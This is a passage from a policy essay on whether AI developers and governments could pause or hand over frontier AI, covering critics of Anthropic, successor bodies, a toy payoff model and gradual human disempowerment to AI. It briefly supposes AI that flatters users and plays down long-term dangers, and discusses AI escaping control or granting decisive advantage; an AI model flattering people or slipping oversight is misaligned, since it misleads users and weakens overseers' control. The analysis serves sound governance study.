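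Many critics do not think this excuses the company. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, helped launch *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to win over investors and the public. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale raised over $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

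The statement also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The company did weaken them, but "quietly" is hard to defend because it published a long explanation the same day. The signers agree more about Anthropic than about AI. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Guillaume Verdon, a leader of a movement to speed up AI. That may be why they do not ask the company to stop in the statement.

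*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published twelve days later, partly answers the charge of racing. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed. This explains why a careful company might want to be at the front, but it gives outsiders no way to check that the company is careful.

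Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, agrees with Amodei that China matters but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks a slowdown within one country would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Being able to end the pause limits the risk that a rival gains from it.

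The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic's proposed waiting periods are too short. He compares AI development to driving fast through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver has to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add only 12 weeks.

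Another problem with the companies' argument is that it treats rivals' behavior as fixed. Anthropic once hoped its policy would encourage others to match it in a "race to the top," and by its own account that partly worked. If companies can influence each other this way, withdrawing a promise can also encourage rivals to withdraw theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. He also reports that many close observers regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now think all AI companies' safety commitments are worthless.

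The argument against leaving the field to a careless competitor also does not apply to every promise the companies have dropped. OpenAI's charter promised to put its staff and computers behind a careful competitor, which would have made a careless company less likely to win. The obstacle to keeping that promise is that OpenAI would have to admit that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, but OpenAI could now point to more than 1,000 people who say it is not safe.

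Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would accept limits that applied to everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It said OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and it urged every leading lab to make the same commitment, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Supporting limits in general doesn't restrict a company until a government adopts one. A bill with Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be a better test, because it would bind Anthropic for at least four times as long as the company has chosen to bind itself.

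## Whether the conditions could hold for those steering AI

Most of the promises AI companies have made to stop or step aside were unilateral, with no successor body, exit terms or deal with rivals. Many earlier incumbents had at least some of these when they gave up power.

| Case | Who decided? | Could it have carried on? | What took over? | What did those in charge keep? | Could anyone undo it? | Did a rival gain? |
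|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish parliament, 1707 | Its members | Yes, under English pressure | British parliament | Seats, old investments | Only with English votes | England |
| Japan's domains, 1871 | A few ministers | Many were in debt | Prefectures | Stipends | Hardly | The central government |
| League of Nations, 1946 | Member states | Barely | United Nations | States kept their own power | In theory | No |
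| American bombs, 1946 | No agreement | Yes | Nothing | The bombs | Nothing to undo | Both sides feared it |
| Coal and steel, 1951 | Six governments | France expected to lose its advantage | High Authority | Ownership, a say in the Council | No exit clause | No, all were bound |
| German mark, 1999 | The government | Yes | European Central Bank | One vote, strict rules | No procedure | Partners gained votes |
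| Comsat's control of Intelsat, 1973 | The US government | Perhaps, with fewer partners | Intelsat's board and staff | Its investment, a contract | Only if members agreed | Other members |
| Internet naming, 2016 | The US government | Yes | ICANN | American jurisdiction | By law, at a cost | No |
| Spain's Cortes, 1976 | Its members | Not for long | An elected parliament | A chance to stand for election | Not easily | The opposition |
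| Civil Aeronautics Board, 1984 | Congress | Yes | Markets, other agencies | Six years' notice | By a new law | No |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Three republics' leaders | Perhaps as a looser union | 15 countries | Little for Gorbachev | No | Yeltsin |
| South Africa's bombs, 1990–91 | The president | Yes | Nothing | Uranium, scientists | With years of work | No |
| Ukraine's warheads, 1994–96 | President and parliament | Only at great cost | Russia took them | Fuel, aid, assurances | No | Russia |

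In five of these cases, the decision-makers could have kept the old arrangement at little immediate risk: the American bombs, the German mark, Internet naming, the Civil Aeronautics Board and South Africa's bombs. The American bombs were the only case in which the old arrangement survived, and the only one in which a dangerous rival could have exploited the change. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, but the leading AI developers are also strong incumbents with rivals, so the failed 1946 talks over the American bombs are the closest match.

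### A successor body

A company that gave up frontier AI could pass its work to a competitor, to its own government or to a joint project of several governments. No government or international organization was publicly known to run a frontier project when Bostrom (2025) wrote *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, so a national or joint project would have to be set up before it could take over the work.

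*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over AGI development. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct companies to work for national defense. Officials might be able to use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train frontier models, although it is unclear whether the act allows this without Congress. If they did, companies would have about as much choice about giving up frontier development as Japan's lords had about giving up their domains in 1871.

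Forethought would prefer a government-led project to a private one, because company boards were not designed to govern political power and have not been tested at it. It also thinks a government that took over a private project later would act hastily and probably leave other countries out. Its preferred successor is a coalition of democracies, in which the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It holds these views weakly, and they depend on taking seriously the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government.

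Forethought would give each member of the coalition a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. If each country had one vote, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Forethought would fix the numbers because advanced technology might let a country multiply its population quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, to outvote the others. But fixed votes could become very disproportionate over time.

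Fixed votes would also protect the strongest member from losing voting share as Comsat did in Intelsat. In Forethought's coalition, the balance of votes would change only when the members renegotiated their agreement after a set number of years. The weaker members would then need something to bargain with, and an agreement that did not continue by default if the talks failed.

Bostrom doubts that a new international body would work. It would take a long time to create, offer little to those who now hold power, and struggle to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. These objections apply more to a United Nations project than to a few democracies working together. The United States would also have to concede less in a small coalition, which is partly why Forethought favors one.

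### Exit terms that incumbents might accept

Bostrom's alternative is to let people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. In one version, a single American company buys up its competitors, and the government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it. All of its shares earn profits, but some carry one vote each and others carry 10 or 1,000. Founders might receive shares with 1,000 votes, while investors from any one foreign country might together be limited to 20 percent of the company.

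A developer that merged into this company would get a stake in its successor, much as members of the Scottish parliament got seats at Westminster. Investors would profit from AGI even if another team built it. Founders with enough votes would also keep much of their control, which would make the merger easier to accept but mean they had given up less power.

Shares are much less useful as compensation for stopping. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026 because they expected it to keep building and selling better models. If every frontier company had to stop, a large part of that value could disappear, and compensating shareholders in full might cost a government trillions of dollars. A limited industry-wide slowdown would be far cheaper, since each company could keep its existing business.

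Some of the people in charge may also care more about influence than money. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that a careful company in the lead can raise standards across the industry would want a say in how the successor trained its models, and a payment would be a poor substitute for that.

Governments would also need terms on which to give up power. In Bostrom's plan, the United States would promise not to nationalize the AGI company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. It would keep the power to block unsafe products and to halt work on more advanced models. These promises would be a modest sacrifice, and the plan's main attraction is that it resembles what already exists. A government that joined Forethought's coalition would give up more, because other countries would vote on what the project did.

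### Rivals that do not take the lead

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower progress. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains why their support was not enough. The companies had not agreed on what to slow down, such as the computing power they use or their models' abilities. If even one major developer refused, the risk would be almost as high. Some people also argued that the president could use antitrust law to stop competitors from coordinating.

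Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that some kinds of coordination between companies would need the government's help for legal reasons. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord showed that the main American rivals could sign a common document, but it did not make them slow down.

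China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks the dismissal reflected fear of American containment, and that China's position could change as Chinese companies find dangers in their own models. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each country learn what has gone wrong in the other, though neither gives up any power by using it.

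Rivals would also need a way to check on each other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" based on the specialized chips that frontier training requires. Governments would limit how many chips companies could make and export, and would track each one from the factory to its user. The chips could be designed not to run without a license or beyond a set number of calculations. Better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer calculations, so officials would have to keep revising the limit. Some of the hardware is not ready, and the plan does not assume that governments are willing to use it.

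Checks on chips might avoid part of the problem that defeated the atomic talks of 1946. Two countries could idle similar shares of their chips on the same day, and either could restart if the other cheated. The concessions proposed in 1946 were less equal and harder to reverse. But an equal pause would still preserve the leader's advantage, and rivals objected to the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

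The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* deals with this by removing the lead. In its scenario, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call a recommendation rather than a prediction, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up. Countries also choose to enter "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests they could destroy each other's AI chips if the deal broke down. The leading companies and the United States would have to give up their advantage completely, which is more than they would give up under the other proposals.

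Bostrom would use shares to weaken the motive for racing. Chinese investors with a stake in an American company would have less reason to want it to fail and some say in what it built. He admits this is "certainly not enough" to make rivals abandon their own projects at present. Owning shares might lead them to hurry less, and could matter more if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

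### Promises that bind

The September accord does little to make promises reliable. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation.

Amodei has proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. They make a broken promise easier to discover, but bank supervisors are also backed by a regulator that can impose penalties. The law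 Amodei outlines would require other companies to have evaluators too.

A government project would need its own restraints. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to reject proposals to train a new model or expand what AI systems may do. This board would be stronger than Anthropic's trust, which cannot veto a change to the company's safety policy. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it. Congress could still abolish the board, and other countries would have no say in that decision.

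Promises to other countries are harder to secure because no court can force a powerful state to keep them. Bostrom suggests placing many of the AGI company's data centers abroad, where host governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word. However, each additional site gives thieves another place to steal a model. He also mentions hardware that several parties could disable together. Ukraine had no such safeguards after it sent its last warheads to Russia.

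This kind of leverage might not last. Forethought points out that other countries might gain access to the leader's models by threatening to withhold parts needed to make advanced chips. But a project with superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy and build what it needed. Its partners could then lose their leverage before the agreement was due for renegotiation.

### Steps that can be undone

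Incumbents can try a pause without giving up their position for good. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes building pauses into a government project from the start. Technical staff and leaders could each call an emergency halt, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. The government would also keep the option of abandoning the race and turning to diplomacy.

Other steps are permanent, such as publishing research or releasing a model for anyone to download. It therefore makes sense to begin with matching pauses and leave permanent concessions until each side has seen how the other behaves. The same caution applies to handing a company's models to a government, which might keep copies even if it promised to return them.

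Forethought's interim agreement gives members a chance to correct their mistakes. Forethought argues that people will design a better government for a world with AGI if they have more time to think and help from AI. Bostrom likewise intends his model only for the period before full superintelligence. But a date for renegotiation protects members only if they still have some power when it arrives. Forethought expects the project's governing board to have the final say over its AI by default. If one government controlled the board in practice and the AI gave that government a decisive strategic advantage, it could ignore the date.

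### Enough time

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. From this, they calculate that AI itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put less than a 4 percent chance on a speedup that large by November. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of AI that can replace top researchers between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. These forecasts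 have changed a lot in three months and could change again, but anyone planning a transfer of power may have only about a year.

Some earlier incumbents acted that quickly. Suárez got his reform through the Cortes within five months of taking office, and the six coal and steel states signed their treaty less than a year after Schuman's announcement. But the talks that ended Comsat's control of Intelsat took 27 months. In the quick cases, the main parties wanted an agreement or had already lost much of their ability to prevent one. Neither is yet true of the United States and China. In September, Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

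Emergencies would leave even less time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests reporting them through a channel modeled on CRITIC, which sends urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. A faster warning would help only if officials had already decided how to respond.

Incumbents can gain some of the time they need by pausing together, as Lifland and colleagues recommend. Amodei opposes a pause, but he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make their models safer. A pause is also the easiest step to undo, so the lack of a successor body or a complete set of exit terms is a weak reason to delay one, and the fear that rivals would carry on is a better reason.

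### Would a winner share its power?

One developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage before any of these conditions held. It would then have far more to share and, with no rivals, less need to exploit anyone. Bostrom imagines a person who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives 0.1 percent of them to the people alive today, or about 10 solar systems each. He thinks at least one major investor in AI is probably that generous, and that governments could pay for something similar with a tiny fraction of their income.

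Bostrom does not rely on this. The riches might never appear, and people might behave differently after such a huge change. Some people also want to have more than others, and no amount of wealth can give that to all of them.

More importantly, a winner could share its wealth while keeping all of its power. Keeping control would preserve the option of sharing it later, so the winner would always have a reason to wait. It would no longer depend on voters, customers or allies, and would lose much of the outside pressure that encourages powerful people to behave well. A developer that could dominate everyone would also see no warning signs of decline like those that preceded free elections in Taiwan and South Korea.

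For these reasons, a deal to share power is more likely before anyone knows who will win the race. A developer that might lose has a reason to accept a guaranteed share, but this reason disappears once it has won.

Some people defend concentrated control because a single project would not have to cut corners to beat a competitor and could apply one set of safety rules. They also argue that if many people had AI that could design new weapons, one of them might use it. In the most optimistic version of their argument, rulers behave badly mainly because they fear losing power and are surrounded by flatterers, so a completely secure ruler with an honest AI adviser might become kinder over time.

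We can't test this claim against history, because no ruler has been that secure. The people who fight hardest for such power may also be worse than average, and nobody could remove a ruler who turned out to be cruel. The argument about safety is stronger, but it supports having few developers rather than one person in charge. Several governments could control a single project, as Forethought proposes, and each could object to what the others wanted to do with it.

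### Staying or leaving: an illustrative calculation

Whether an incumbent gains by leaving the AI race depends heavily on its rivals, as a simple model shows. Suppose that controlling the outcome of AI development is worth 1 to the incumbent, and that losing the race or suffering a disaster is worth 0. Staying in the race is worth p(1 − d), where p is the chance of winning and d is the chance of disaster. Leaving is worth qs(1 − d′), where s is the share of the benefits that others promise the incumbent, q is the chance that they keep the promise, and d′ is the chance of disaster after it leaves.

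The numbers in this example are invented. The incumbent has a 60 percent chance of winning. Others promise it a 40 percent share if it leaves, and there is a 90 percent chance that they will keep their word.

| Choice | Chance of disaster | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the race | 50% | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Leave alone while rivals race on | 50% | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Leave under an agreement that binds rivals | 10% | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.324 |

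The offer is the same in both kinds of departure, but leaving is worthwhile only if the rivals are bound too, because binding them makes the world safer. Even then the advantage is small. Staying becomes the better choice if the incumbent puts its own chance of winning above about 65 percent, the chance that the race ends in disaster below 46 percent, or the chance that the others keep their promise below about 83 percent. An incumbent certain of victory would demand at least 62 percent of the benefits. American officials who expected to keep their atomic lead for twenty years were similarly confident.

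Whether an agreement is possible also depends on the number of rivals. With these figures, each developer needs a share of at least 37 percent to prefer the agreement. An agreement could satisfy two developers and leave 26 percent for everyone else. Three would need 111 percent in total, so no agreement could satisfy them all unless at least one became less confident of winning or more worried about disaster.

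The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that a developer that loses the race gets nothing, even if there is no disaster. If losing safely were worth 0.2, staying would be worth 0.34, more than the agreement. The model also assumes that 40 percent of the benefits are worth 40 percent as much as all of them. If the benefits were as enormous as Bostrom imagines, a 40 percent share might be worth almost as much as the whole. Valuing that share at 0.9 would make even leaving on its own worth about 0.41 to a developer, more than staying. An incumbent that mainly wanted to be ahead of others would value the share at much less than 0.4.

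Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the incumbent can change some of them. Moving faster may raise both its chance of winning and the chance of disaster. The incumbent can also pause and decide again later, whereas the model allows only one decision. A company's founders, staff and investors, and its government, may disagree about what winning is worth.

The largest omission from this analysis is the people outside the race. They would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, but the analysis includes only the incumbent's own loss. An incumbent that cared about them would accept a smaller share in return for an agreement that made everyone safer.

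## Losing control to AI without deciding to

People could lose power to AI through thousands of small choices, such as which jobs to automate and whose advice to follow, without anyone choosing to give up control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen even if AI improves steadily and no AI system tries to seize power.

### Why institutions have needed people

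Governments and markets serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important, though less visible, reason is that institutions have always needed human work.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run his police, and they can refuse orders, as some Soviet officers said they did during the August 1991 coup.

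Companies have needed workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell. In the United States, pay for labor has been about 60 percent of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. If AI does most of the work, most of that pay will stop, and unless governments redistribute the profits, companies will have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

The nearest evidence comes from oil states. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens, and they can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Oil states are only a partial test, because they still need human soldiers and officials. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a new source of income does not automatically free a government from its voters.

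### Pressure from several sides

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of jobs and decision-making. A company in which people approve every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for AI. Some people may stop training for jobs that AI can't do yet, because they expect it will soon be able to. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defense.

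AI could also change which beliefs and practices survive. In the past, a belief or practice that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI can produce and spread most of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could last without healthy communities to pass them on.

Governments might regulate companies that went too far, and voters might replace governments that failed to do so. But a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to influence both governments and voters, as tobacco companies did for decades. Some remedies also create new dependence. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely more on the state at a time when the state relied less on them.

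In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but have little say over the economy or the law. In the worst one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI representatives that argue for each person's interests. They expect limits on AI to work only for a while. The more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and a country that adopted such rules on its own might fall behind.

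### Skills that are hard to get back

People often delegate decisions but keep the means to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, explains how institutions might lose the means to recover. He imagines governments that rely on AGI to sort information and allocate resources. The system favors urgent, emotional issues, so officials keep moving staff from long-term planning to the latest crisis, and economists who forecast slow-moving risks leave. Eventually, rebuilding that expertise would cost more than any agency could justify, because AI already does the job faster. Sahoo calls this a "capacity cascade". Unlike South Africa, which kept its nuclear scientists,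 such an agency would have no experts left to start again with.

In Sahoo's simulation, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Formal ways to contest AI decisions, and budgets weighted toward high-impact problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from his equations rather than measurements of real agencies, so they are a poor guide to timing. He proposes deliberate inefficiency, with governments protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring people to deliberate on some decisions even if AI could make them faster.

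The law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that today's AI is already damaging institutions. Staff who pass their work to AI get less practice and teach their successors less. Automation removes points at which someone might have objected or taken responsibility. People who work with AI instead of each other also lose some of the trust and shared purpose that hold an institution together. In their view, institutions suffer even when the AI is right, because people lose their skills, and when it is wrong, people spend their time finding and fixing its errors.

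Hartzog and Silbey mention the March of Dimes' change of mission as an example of how institutions adapt. An organization whose staff mostly approved AI recommendations might find it harder to adapt.

The article's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. It cites a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which office workers and other professionals reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. These self-reports from individuals cannot show that courts or universities are failing. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell places the article in "the prophetic genre" and finds its remedies rather generic.

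*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, counts following AI's advice as disempowering only when it distorts someone's view of reality or leads to judgments or actions that are not truly their own. A similar test could apply to institutions. A court can use AI to find precedents without losing much control, but it loses a great deal if its judges can no longer tell whether the precedents apply.

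### Could AI warn people in time?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power if AI did what people wanted. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Truthful AI could warn them that they were about to lose control and help them reach an agreement. Because the process would be gradual, they could also respond to problems as they appeared, with better tools than anyone has now.

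But leaders sometimes ignore warnings, as King Louis-Philippe did in 1848. Even leaders who accept a warning may disagree about who should make the first concession, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

People can also choose an AI that does not warn them. Davidson tries to build the best case against his own view by imagining about 20 frontier companies competing for customers who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. Truthful AI is still on sale in this scenario, but only a shrinking minority wants it. He finds the scenario more convincing than he expected.

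### Owners and voters

Davidson's other main objection is that people would still own property. If human work lost its value, the profits from AI would go to whoever owned the companies and computers, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. Presidents and ministers would keep their legal authority. He therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful. He roughly estimates that everyone losing power even though AI is technically aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

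This is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose power, but most people own few assets and so could still lose it. Owners would also depend on courts and police to protect their property, so they would be only as secure as their influence over the state. Legal authority is a weak safeguard too if officials no longer understand what they are approving. A ministry's AI might faithfully pursue the ministry's goals while the minister had little idea how.

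Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He may be right, but nobody can be sure in advance that an AI is well aligned, which is a reason to keep the ability to take back control of those decisions.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to the picture of society behind Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He thinks they describe feedback that worsens the problem but neglect feedback that could slow it, such as protest. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. AI also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers were.

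Jedlička also doubts that the change would happen the same way everywhere. Europe has stronger labor protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over technology. Some societies might limit AI while others embrace it, and fear of the change could cause conflict before AI became powerful enough to replace most people.

Resistance makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but it can fail, as it did when the Luddites tried to stop the power loom. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make later protests easier to suppress, and countries that held back on AI could lose out to competitors. Strikes are most likely to work while employers still need the strikers, so much depends on whether people notice the danger before they lose that leverage.

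Kulveit and colleagues also start from the uncertain claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. They admit that there is often no outside standard for measuring this. Without one, it would be hard to distinguish influence that people had lost to AI from influence they never had.

### What people have delegated so far

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee all public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

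Diella seems to have received a title but little power. A year later, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that public procurement would start using AI that autumn. Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) described "Minister Diella" presenting a new centralized purchasing system on November 17, 2026. But Rama said at the launch that technology would support each step and people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026).

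Albania could therefore reverse the appointment easily. The greater risk for now may be that calling Diella a minister hides who is responsible. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) finds that the government's plans for AI have moved ahead of the legal and technical foundations needed to use it safely. The people who build and run an AI system might also take bribes, even if the system can't. The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to a report by the investigative network OCCRP, relayed in 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*.

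In 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency used AI while cutting federal spending and staff. One of its engineers had a language model pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel, and Veterans Affairs said its own officials reviewed the results. People chose to make the cuts, and AI helped them choose where. A later government can sign new contracts, but it may struggle to replace experienced staff who have left.

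Companies have let software trade shares and recommend products for years. AI developers now use their models to help develop the next ones. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and his colleagues calculate, doing without it would slow the company by about 40 percent. Anthropic could still give up this help, and its 14-day waiting period is a small step in that direction. But the slowdown would grow as AI gets better. If AI made progress five times as fast, the company would slow by 80 percent without it.

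### Disuse, runaway reform or neither?

More than a fifth of the international organizations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted as dead simply fell into disuse. This resembles gradual disempowerment because nobody decides on it. But organizations usually fall into disuse when their members lose interest or prefer another body, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, parliaments and ministries might stay busy, and the decisions that pass through them could matter more than ever.

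The early stages of losing control to AI look more like Gorbachev's reforms, each of which he thought he could control. A government that automated its tax office, then its courts, then much of its army might have a good reason each time. But Gorbachev's reforms helped rivals who openly sought his power. Officials who slowly came to depend on AI might have no such rival to alert them that they were losing control.

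The later stages more closely resemble a single power falling into disuse while the office survives. In 1708 Queen Anne refused to approve a bill that Parliament had passed, and no British monarch has done so since, although no law has removed the power. Monarchs lost their influence partly through conflict, since Parliament had fought a civil war against one king and helped overthrow another in the previous century. The power also passed to politicians whom voters could eventually remove.

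King Charles III still has the right to refuse a bill, though using it would probably cause a constitutional crisis. A minister who had approved an AI's recommendations for twenty years would also have the right to refuse one, but she might have no staff left who could tell her which to refuse.
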